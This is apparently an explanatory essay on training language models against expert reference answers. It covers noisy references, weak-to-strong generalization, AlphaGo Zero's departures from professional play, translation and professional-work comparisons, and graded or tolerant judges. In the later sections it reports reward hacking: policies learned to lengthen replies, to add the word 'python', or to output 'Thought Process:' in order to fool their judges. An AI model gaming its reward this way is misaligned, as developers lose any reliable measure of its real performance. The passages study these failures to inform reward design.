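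The formula stops applying once the policy learns to predict the expert's mistakes. As long as their mistakes are unrelated, agreement can't rise above the expert's accuracy, $e$. If an expert is right on 80% of questions and the policy agrees with the expert on 87%, the two must be making the same mistake on at least 7%. A developer who knows roughly how accurate the experts are can treat agreement above that level as a warning sign. However, a policy can share many of the expert's mistakes and still agree less than 80% of the time if it also makes mistakes of its own.

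Experiments with faulty rewards have reached different conclusions about how much harm wrong answers do. Earlier theory predicted that noise mainly slows learning as long as the reward still favours correct answers on balance. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found results consistent with this across several kinds of noise and several model families. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title. For its tests with model-generated wrong answers, it rechecked that the answers were wrong, because any correct ones would make noise look less harmful than it is. It also notes that errors in real datasets are often systematic, a kind of error the formula above leaves out.

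The damage a wrong reference does also depends on which answers the policy already gives. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) sorts wrong references by whether the policy's own attempts can produce them. If an expert slips and writes 319 instead of 391 as the product of 17 and 23, the policy will probably never answer 319. All its attempts then score 0 and the reward doesn't change the policy, so the question is wasted but teaches nothing false. If the wrong reference is a popular misconception, the policy may already give it some of the time, and training will make it more common. Systematic errors are therefore more harmful, because they recur across questions and are more likely to match an answer the policy already gives.

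### When the learner already knows more

A learner that avoids an expert's random errors is still limited by the expert's judgment. But a language model may also have learned things in its earlier training that the expert doesn't know. The references then only need to show what the task is, and the model can answer from its own knowledge.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing the human expert with a weak language model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers despite its poor teacher:

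$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one image-recognition test, the teacher scored 56.6%, a student trained on the teacher's labels scored 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels scored 74.9%. Training on the teacher's labels therefore closed 41.5% of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's score with correct labels.

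The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but the size of the gain varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than half when the student was large. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Results were worst when the students predicted which chatbot response people would prefer, where they usually recovered only about 10%. This task is the closest to judging open-ended answers, so the better results on the other tasks may not carry over to expert references.

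#### The pattern of the teacher's mistakes

Burns and colleagues also varied the pattern of the mistakes while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. In one experiment, the wrong labels came from a model that saw only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce those mistakes perfectly, and it barely improved on the teacher. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

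A more extreme version added the teacher's label to every question, so that the student could copy it. The student then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the label.

In the main experiments, the students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is the warning sign described above. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires correct answers, which a developer in this position doesn't have.

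Changing the training objective worked better. The researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change gives the reference answers less weight, and it helps only if the student's own predictions are better than the teacher's.

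Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues caution against extrapolating from this result. Human mistakes could be much easier to copy than those of a small language model. Language models learn from text written by people, so a more capable model may be very good at predicting what a human expert would say, but the students in these experiments had probably learned little about how a small language model goes wrong. They were also trained by fine-tuning on labels, whereas reinforcement learning that keeps raising the reward for agreement could lead a model to copy mistakes more thoroughly.

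#### Theory since 2025

Later theoretical work has tried to explain why a student departs from its teacher at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher, it has stronger constraints against fitting every detail, or its training stops before it learns the teacher's errors. The paper looks for another mechanism in students with none of these advantages.

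The early-stopping explanation matches what Burns and colleagues observed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a simple image-recognition network learning from an even simpler one. With plenty of data, the student first corrected the teacher's labels, but further training could then make the student worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a student is more likely to beat its teacher if it learns the average of the predictions such a teacher might make, rather than one teacher's quirks. This average resembles the pooled judgment in Goldberg's study.

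The gains can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) describe simple networks in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. They also find conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all. These results are for simplified networks, so a developer can't use them to determine which case applies to a language model trained on medical advice.

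*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines failures in four training methods, including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. The worrying cases are those where the strong model is confidently wrong on examples the weak model handles poorly. In these cases, the strong model departs from its weak teacher without improving on it, and the teacher can't detect the error.

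### From questions experts can answer to questions they cannot

A policy can also outdo the expert on questions outside the training set, because the expert's answers limit the reward only on the training questions. Developers can use reference answers only for questions that experts answer correctly, so that matching the expert means being right, and hope that the policy also improves on harder questions. Similarly, a student who practises long multiplication on three-digit numbers can then multiply ten-digit ones, even if the teacher who marked the exercises would make a mistake.

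The direct evidence for such transfer is mixed. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to chess puzzles that people find easy, then tested them on harder puzzles. Training on puzzles rated up to 900 or 1200 generally improved results on puzzles rated up to about 1500, and often beyond. On puzzles rated above 2000, the trained models did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. In their language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, but including harder examples in training generally raised accuracy further.

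#### The limit set by the starting model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues raised a broader doubt that did not concern expert mistakes. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with rewards for correct answers, and asked whether the training had given the models any new abilities.

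Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@256 is about 92%. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a model can solve a problem, even if it rarely does.

The trained models beat their starting models when each had a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the mathematics test Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. In this account, training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

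Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The starting model gave at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than it had before that training, at every number of attempts.

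This finding puts the limit at what the starting model can produce at least occasionally, rather than at the level of the expert's answers. That limit may be above or below the expert's level. If a model already finds a better treatment plan than the expert's in one attempt out of a hundred, training that makes its good reasoning more reliable could be enough for it to overtake the expert. That would be a real gain in competence, because a user who can't tell which of 100 plans is best doesn't benefit from the one good plan among them. If the model never finds the better plan, Yue and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that practice on easier cases will produce it.

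#### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Several later papers dispute that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on simple steps lets a model combine them into solutions it could not produce before. The arithmetic of long solutions supports this. If a problem takes 16 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 65,000 attempts. Raising its reliability to 90% per step raises its success rate to about 18.5%. Even with 1,024 attempts, the starting model would have less than a 2% chance of solving the problem, so by the pass@k measure the trained model has a new ability, even though training only made familiar steps more reliable.

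The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes two stages. At first, training mainly reinforces steps that are already probable, which can narrow the range of problems the model solves. Prolonged training may then raise the probability of promising but rare steps and widen that range again. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result.

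Neither reply removes the difficulty with problems that the policy never solves, because there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt scores 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that training then needs some outside structure, and proposes a curriculum that orders the problems to help the model solve ones it couldn't at first. A developer who relies on expert references can extend such a curriculum only as far as the experts' own knowledge.

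## Evidence that better answers can agree less with experts

If the five-step argument is right, a better answer can earn a lower agreement score than a worse one. To test this, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the expert's answer. In Go, they can use games won, since stronger players win more often. For translations and professional work, the nearest substitute is a blind comparison by people who know the subject.

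### Go

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by learning from thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals, as DeepMind (2017) explains. AlphaGo Zero skipped that step. It started from random moves, with only the rules to go on, and played against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with a forecast of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. This search usually finds a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the following error:

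$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the network's forecast of it. The network's move probabilities are $\mathbf{p}$, and the search's are $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term is a kind of agreement reward, because it is lowest when the network gives the same probabilities as the search. Unlike a reference answer, the target $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ improves during training, because a better network makes the search stronger.

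Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture as the self-taught player to predict the moves in expert human games. They then measured how often each network's most probable move was the one a professional had played. The human-trained network matched the professionals' moves more often, but the self-taught player was beating it within its first 24 hours of training.

Some departures from professional play may not have been improvements, since many positions have several equally good moves. A program's strength also depends on how well it forecasts the winner, which the prediction score doesn't measure, so the self-taught player may have won partly because its forecasts were better.

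In another experiment in the same paper, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games and varied only the architecture. Using one network for both moves and forecasts, instead of two separate ones, slightly lowered accuracy at predicting professional moves but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games. Some of the gain came from faster computation. Still, a developer choosing between these designs by agreement with professionals would have picked the much weaker one.

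AlphaGo Zero's agreement with professional Go players rose and then fell in its corner play. Go players learn standard corner sequences, and the program rediscovered several of them during training. After 47 hours, it preferred a sequence that is common among professionals, but it later preferred a variation they had not known. A reward for matching professional play would have scored the 47-hour version above the later one. The chess models described earlier beat the players they imitated by leaving out occasional blunders. A vote among professionals could also filter out such blunders, but it could not have produced a sequence that none of them played.

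The human players were sometimes right where the program was still wrong. A *ladder*, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, is one of the first things beginners learn. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, and until then human references for such positions would have helped it.

Learning from people did not stop other programs from surpassing them. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and hand-designed inputs, and it beat top professionals 60–0. Its later training rewarded winning, so its early imitation of human games did not limit how well it could play. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858, a gap that predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and it won their match 89–11. Because Master also had different inputs, the whole difference can't be attributed to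 the human games.

### Translation

A translation has no final score, so researchers usually compare it with a human reference. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) asked whether those references were still better than the output of the systems trained on them. They used GPT-4 and a smaller translation model, ALMA, to translate 2,009 sentences from the widely used FLORES-200 collection in each direction between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then rated the references and the machine translations by comparing each only with the source sentence.

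| Translation | KIWI-XXL score | Beats the reference (%) | XCOMET score | Beats the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English: reference | 85.31 | – | 88.82 | – |
| Into English: ALMA | 88.33 | 73.2 | 92.68 | 60.2 |
| Into English: GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79.4 | 94.66 | 54.3 |
| From English: reference | 87.85 | – | 94.42 | – |
| From English: ALMA | 85.62 | 42.2 | 93.07 | 35.5 |
| From English: GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49.1 | 94.21 | 38.1 |

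Both systems scored well above the references when translating into English. The references scored slightly higher on average for translations from English, although the systems' translations scored higher on 35% to 49% of sentences. Two models did all the scoring, without human raters, and their results differed considerably. KIWI-XXL scored GPT-4's English translation above the reference 79% of the time, while XCOMET did so only 54% of the time.

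How FLORES-200 was built may explain much of the gap between the two directions. Translators started with English sentences and translated them into the other languages. When a system translates into English, the reference is therefore the original sentence, and the system's input is a translation of it. Any change the translator made to the meaning will look like a flaw in the reference.

Xu and colleagues' example seems to be such a case. The reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where CEP is Haiti's electoral council. In the Chinese sentence, Martelly is chosen for the council for the fifth time, and both systems translated this faithfully. Xu and colleagues treat the reference as flawed because it leaves out information. But Martelly was Haiti's president, so the English most likely means that this was the fifth council under him, and the Chinese was probably wrong.

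The results into English are therefore weak evidence on whether the systems translate better than professionals. They also show that a reference can be a poor match for its question. In that case, a strict agreement reward would penalize a policy for accurately translating the text it was given. The results from English are a fairer comparison with human translators, and there the systems came close to the references but did not surpass them on average.

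Xu and colleagues conclude that imitating references "inherently caps" a model's performance. They instead scored the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's translation of each sentence, then trained ALMA to prefer the highest-scoring of the three and avoid the lowest. The new model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of a translation competition. However, the test score was an average from three scoring models, and two of them had also been used to choose the training examples. Some of the improvement may come from ALMA learning to produce translations that those two models score highly.

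#### Specialists grade translations of Galen

More reliable evidence comes from *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), in which specialists graded translations of Galen, a second-century Greek physician. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translated the same 20 passages, ten from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two published English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that had never appeared in English. At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had produced it, and settled disagreements by discussion. A minor error counted as 1 point, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 25. The score was 100 minus the error points per 100 words, so a 200-word passage whose only error was critical would score 87.5.

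The models averaged 95.2 on the theoretical work and 79.9 on the drug recipes. Zainaldin and colleagues then compared these grades with seven automatic measures of agreement with human reference translations, including BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. The specialists graded Claude's translation of one passage from the drug book 97.9, but it scored only 13.8 out of 100 on BLEU. A ChatGPT translation that the specialists had graded 0 scored 73.3 on COMET, a neural measure that also uses the Greek text. That score was only three points below the COMET average for the drug book.

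On the drug book, where quality varied widely, the best of the seven measures correlated at 0.85 with the specialists' grades, and BLEU correlated at 0.42. On the theoretical work, where nearly all the translations were good, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.13. Agreement could separate disastrous translations from decent ones but could not pick out the best of the good ones, so an agreement reward would help a poor translator improve but give a good one little guidance. The study could have missed a modest relationship, because it had only 30 translations of the theoretical work, all close in quality. A correlation near zero means that the reward would be mostly noise, not that it would favour worse translations.

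Experts still lead in only part of this field. The specialists never graded the human translations, so the study can't show how often the models' translations were as good or better. But the experts were clearly ahead on rare technical terms. The models' translations of two passages from the drug book, in which about 42% of the vocabulary was rare, scored an average of 33.8, while those of the book's other passages averaged 91.4. The models mistranslated the names of plants and minerals, including some that have an unambiguous English equivalent and give specialists little trouble. References that contained those names would have taught the models something. On ordinary explanatory prose, the models may have matched or even beaten the scholars.

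#### When the references follow different conventions

Even two good references can train a policy toward different answers. For the theoretical work, the models' translations usually scored closer to one published version on word-based measures (in 67% to 73% of comparisons) but closer to the other on COMET (in 77%).

*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) describes a similar problem in the instructions given to translators for four collections of social media posts. In one collection, translators corrected stretched-out words such as "gooooaaaal", while in the others they stretched the equivalent word in the target language. The two collections that differed most shared only five of twelve such rules. Language models got higher agreement scores when their prompts included the rules behind the references. Some disagreement with a reference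 therefore reflects a different convention and isn't evidence about quality.

### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that the Galen study lacks, for a wide range of office work. The OpenAI researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their real work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with supporting files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average.

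For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's product with the models' without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and graders made nine comparisons per model on each task. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. That share is probably higher for current models, because newer systems have replaced all seven and the results of successive OpenAI models had been rising roughly in a straight line.

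These results give a rough estimate of how often a strict agreement reward would make a model's answers worse. Suppose a developer used the professionals' products as reference answers and trained a model until it copied them. The model would improve on the tasks where it had lost to the professional, get worse on those where it had won, and stay about as good on those where it had tied. The 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 combines wins and ties, so it is an upper limit on the share of tasks where the reward would make that model worse.

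If a model beat the experts on 40 tasks out of 100, tied on 8 and lost on 52, training it to copy them would make 40 products worse and 52 better. Average quality might well rise, even though the model would lose its best work. Counting tasks alone, copying would do more harm than good once wins outnumbered losses. Because some tasks are ties, that can happen well before the model wins half of them.

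The graders' mistakes also affect the estimate. Two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If we leave ties aside and assume that all graders are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the earlier formula for agreement between a policy and an expert puts each grader's accuracy at about 82%. By the same formula, if graders report that a model won 47.6% of comparisons, its true share of wins would be about 46%, so the noise hardly matters there. But a reported share of 30% would mean a true share of only about 19%. Noisy grading can therefore make the reward look wrong more often than it is. This calculation treats every disagreement between graders as a mistake, although some may be differences of taste. Graders may also have recognized some models from their answers, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

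A model that wins a comparison can still have something to learn from the professional. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. If a model won because of its layout but got a figure wrong, training it with a judge that compared only the figures would help correct the error. The share of wins also describes only where training would end up. At each step, the model's attempt that is closest to the professional's gets the highest reward, and that attempt may also be its best.

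The tasks may favour the models. Each request includes all the context needed, whereas professionals often have to work out what the problem is. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The tasks also exclude work that depends heavily on unwritten know-how or on talking to other people. In those areas, models may still have much more to learn from professionals' answers.

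### Expert writing

Experts may still write better than models. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from that assumption in *Aligning Autoresearch* and try to build a reward from it. They removed one section from published computer science papers and had models write a replacement of about the same length. Asked to choose between the two, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the model's version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. With a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring a text, the model's version won every time.

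The models' higher scores could mean that they wrote better than the scientists or that the judges scored poorly. Li and colleagues concluded that the judges were at fault, and looked for rubrics that would rank the expert's text higher. They had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the expert's score relative to the model's. On papers set aside for checking, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The early rubrics had listed everything in the paper, which favoured sections that summarized it all. The later ones favoured sections that kept to their own purpose and left out needless detail.

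The researchers then used the new rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. They repeated the experiment with fiction and with highly rated Wikipedia articles. The scores below are scaled so that the experts' own text gets 10.

| Writer | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
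| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Best other model | 9.4 | 6.8 | 8.9 |

The experts come first in every column, but Li and colleagues had selected rubrics that ranked experts first. The experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones. This suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a person wrote the text, since that alone would not explain why the lead grows with the quality of the writing.

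Other results make the experts' lead less certain. The researchers scored the paper sections with three sets of rubrics and reported each model's lowest score. On one of those sets, eight of the ten models outscored the human text. In small blind trials, the researchers preferred the trained model to its untrained version by 16 to 2 on paper sections and by 19 to 1 on stories. These trials suggest that training improved the writing, but they didn't include the experts' text. The study therefore identifies specific faults in the models' writing but doesn't show that readers would prefer the experts' writing.

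In the story experiment, the rubric score also rose while resemblance to the human text fell. Training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2 but lengthened the average sentence from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. A combined measure of resemblance, which also covers features such as punctuation and paragraphing, fell from 0.68 to 0.61. When Li and colleagues added a reward for matching these features of the human text, resemblance rose to 0.71 and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

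#### When the gap to the expert closes

This method can teach a model only for as long as the experts write better in some way that a rubric can describe. Each round looks for the rubric $R$ that maximizes the gap

$$G(R) = \overline{R(\text{expert text})} - \overline{R(\text{model text})}$$

where the bars denote averages over the examples. As long as the experts are better at something, a rubric that measures it gives a positive gap, and training on that rubric improves the model. Li and colleagues repeat the process until they can no longer find a gap. If the model has caught up with the experts on everything the rubrics can measure, the method then has nothing left to teach it.

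A trained model can outscore the experts on a single rubric, as it did on the first set of paper rubrics, by 11.3 to 10. The limit comes from how the researchers choose the rubrics. If a model were already better than the experts in most respects, the search would still select criteria on which the experts did better and pass over those on which the model was ahead. If the experts had no such advantage left, they could score higher only because of superficial differences, such as punctuation habits. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the optimizing model to avoid "superficial tells", but that instruction doesn't provide a better example to learn from.

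How soon the signal runs out depends on how good the experts' examples are. Against GPT-5.6, the gap for poorly written papers was already about a quarter of the gap for well-written ones. Li and colleagues expect that the search would probably find no useful rubrics if the human examples were weak and the model was strong.

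## Judges that may accept answers other than the expert's

Developers can make the reward depend less on the expert by keeping the reference answer but letting the judge give full or higher marks to some answers that differ from it. They can allow several degrees of difference, but only the more generous ones help a policy that knows more than the expert.

### Four degrees of tolerance

In the lease example, the lawyer listed four obligations and overlooked a fifth. A judge could give full marks only to summaries with the same meaning as the lawyer's, whatever their wording. It could also give partial credit to summaries that come close. A more tolerant judge would give full marks to any summary at least as good as the lawyer's, and the most tolerant would give extra marks to a better one. The table shows how a judge that makes no mistakes might score four summaries under each rule.

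| The policy's summary | Same meaning | Closeness | At least as good | Extra for better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the lawyer's four in other words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Omits one of the four | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adds the obligation the lawyer missed | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Adds an invented obligation | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under the first two rules, the expert's answer still limits what the policy can learn, because the lawyer's own list gets the top score and the better summary scores lower. Under the third rule the two tie, so the reward no longer favors stopping at four obligations, but only the fourth rule encourages the policy to look for a fifth.

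The last two rules require the judge to tell the real fifth obligation from the invented one. Neither appears in the reference, so the judge has to read the lease or know the law. The judge's competence, rather than the lawyer's, then limits what training can teach. The policy can keep the improvements that the judge recognizes, but training still penalizes the others.

The first degree of tolerance has a different benefit, which is to give the policy credit for knowing what the expert knew even when it writes the answer differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by automatic graders. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation.

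### Partial credit for closeness

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give graded credit without a separate judge. They use the policy's own probabilities to measure how closely an answer $y$ is connected to the reference $a$:

$$\rho(y,a) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(y\mid s_j,x)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid s_j,x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(y\mid s_j,x)}$$

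Here $s_1,\dots,s_M$ are lines of reasoning that the policy produced for the question $x$. The reward is the average probability of reaching the expert's reference answer from each line, with more weight on lines that are likely to lead to $y$. It is high when the reasoning that leads to $y$ would also lead to the reference. In one example the reference was 14, and the policy's answers of 14, 13 and 94 scored 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004.

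A better answer that comes from different reasoning scores poorly. Suppose the policy has two equally likely lines of reasoning. One leads to the expert's answer 90% of the time and to a better answer 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The expert's answer then scores 0.82 and the better answer 0.18.

The policy gives each answer half the time, so its average reward is 0.50, which is also how often it matches the expert exactly. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward always equals the rate of exact matches. Some paraphrases can outscore the reference itself, but the average reward reaches its ceiling of 1 only if the policy always gives the expert's answer, just as with exact matching.

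Graded credit does help a policy that is still worse than the expert. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on university-level questions outside mathematics and tested it on six question sets with settled answers. Its average score rose from 38.9 to 52.3 with graded credit, compared with 49.5 when exact matching provided the reward and 51.8 when a separate judge model did.

### Credit for matching or beating the reference

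Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained models to search the web and write research reports. For open-ended tasks, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default) wrote the reference report, so the reference author was not a human expert. A judge read both reports and scored each one separately against the same criteria. The researchers then compared the two totals:

$$S = \frac{J(\text{policy's report})}{J(\text{policy's report}) + J(\text{reference report})}$$

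Here $J$ is the judge's total for a report, between 0 and 1. $S$ is 0.5 when the report and the reference get the same total, and reports with an $S$ of at least 0.5 earned the full quality reward. Those with a lower $S$ earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 of it, or nothing if $S$ was below 0.425. If the reference scores 0.80, for example, a report that scores 0.55 earns nothing, one that scores 0.70 earns half the reward, and reports that score 0.80 and 0.95 both earn all of it.

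Under this third degree of tolerance, a report can surpass the reference without penalty but gains nothing by surpassing it further. The rule may still push the policy somewhat above the reference, because the judge's scores vary and a report that is only just as good as the reference will sometimes be scored as worse.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot to give empathetic replies. The reward was 1 if a judge preferred the chatbot's reply to a fixed reference reply and 0 if not, so copying the reference could not reliably be rewarded. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, and the researchers chose ones with a middling rating of 3 out of 5. They also discarded examples on which the chatbot already beat the reference consistently, because it had little left to learn from them.

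Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reference makes a reward harder to exploit, using WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters. In one run, WorldPM scored each reply on its own. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples, when the policy learned to write longer replies, which scored higher regardless of content. In the other run, the reward was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the reply was better than a fixed reference. Hacking then began after about 4,000 samples, so the reference delayed it but did not prevent it.

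The team's own judge, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, did not show this problem under the same training configuration. WorldPM had nevertheless been slightly more accurate on a fixed set of test comparisons, at 98.0% compared with 93.3% for the team's larger judge, which had to give the right verdict in both orders of presentation. A judge's accuracy on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand a policy trained to maximize its scores.

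The larger judge's accuracy also fell to 69.0% on replies from a model that had not supplied the judge's training examples. This is a problem for both of the more tolerant rules, because a policy that surpasses its reference answers will produce answers unlike those the judge learned from.

### What tolerance costs

A tolerant judge will also accept some answers that are worse than the reference. Let $b$ be the share of departures from the reference that are better than it. Let $t$ be the share of better departures that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of worse ones. Then

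$$\text{share of accepted departures that are better} = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers that differ from the reference, of which 100 are better and 900 are worse. If the judge accepts 70% of the better answers and 20% of the worse ones, it accepts 70 better answers and 180 worse ones. Only 28% of those 250 accepted answers improve on the reference.

| Departures that are better | Worse departures the judge accepts | Accepted departures that are better |
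|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 10% | 5% | 61% |
| 50% | 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 5% | 93% |

In all four rows, the judge accepts 70% of the better departures. It is much more reliable when the policy is close to the expert's level, so a developer might start with a strict judge and relax it as the policy improves.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) give some evidence on how often departures are sound in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They had people check answers to factual questions against the facts, and estimated that about 30% of the answers marked wrong against the references were correct. Many of these were as good as the reference but not better, so 30% is probably too high for $b$.

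#### Random mistakes

Training can still improve the policy when the share is 28%, because it favours the better answers. If the policy gives only departures, the average reward in the example is 0.25, while better answers earn 0.70 on average and worse ones 0.20. The difference between the two acceptance rates, $t-f$, sets the direction of learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference $J$ (unrelated to the earlier uses of that letter).

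The 28% matters more when developers use accepted answers as examples to imitate. Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues trained their model to imitate another model's reports that scored at least 0.475 against the reference. If only 28% of the accepted departures were improvements, the model would mostly be imitating work worse than the reference.

A copy of the reference always scores 1, while a better answer that the judge accepts 70% of the time averages only 0.70. Training would therefore still favour copying, even though the judge is allowed to give better answers full marks. The third degree of tolerance removes the incentive to copy the reference only if the judge never rejects a better answer.

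Extra credit for accepted departures can make up the difference. If each one earned more than $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, better answers would earn more on average than copies. At 1.43, worse departures would average about 0.29, still well below copies. This works only if the judge's mistakes are random. If it always accepts one kind of improvement and never another, training will encourage the first and remove the second.

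Experiments with programming tasks suggest that random false acceptances do limited damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, with false rejections held at 5%, raising the rate of false acceptances from 5% to 50% lowered the best test result during training from 0.892 to 0.878. When both rates were 50%, so that the reward carried no information about correctness, the best result was 0.781. Most settings were run only once.

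#### Mistakes the policy can exploit

The damage is much greater when the policy can predict what the judge will wrongly accept. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The policy did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time. In another study, the judge was prone to accepting phrases that sound like the start of an explanation, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

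The judge in the second case had a reference, so a reference alone is not enough protection. Tolerance adds to the risk because the judge must be able to accept text that looks nothing like the expert's. Extra credit increases the risk further. In the example above, a trick that always worked would earn 1.43, more than a copy of the reference and more than the average reward for a better answer.

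### When the judge knows that the reference is wrong

Whether a judge accepts answers other than the expert's also depends on what it does when its own knowledge contradicts the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 language models in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones, and kept only replacements that the models recognized as wrong. The judges then marked two answers to each question, the true one and one that matched the false reference. They were instructed to mark by the reference, which meant rejecting the true answer and accepting the false one.

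The table shows how often four of the judges graded answers according to the reference on a set of science questions. The false references were the answers to other questions.

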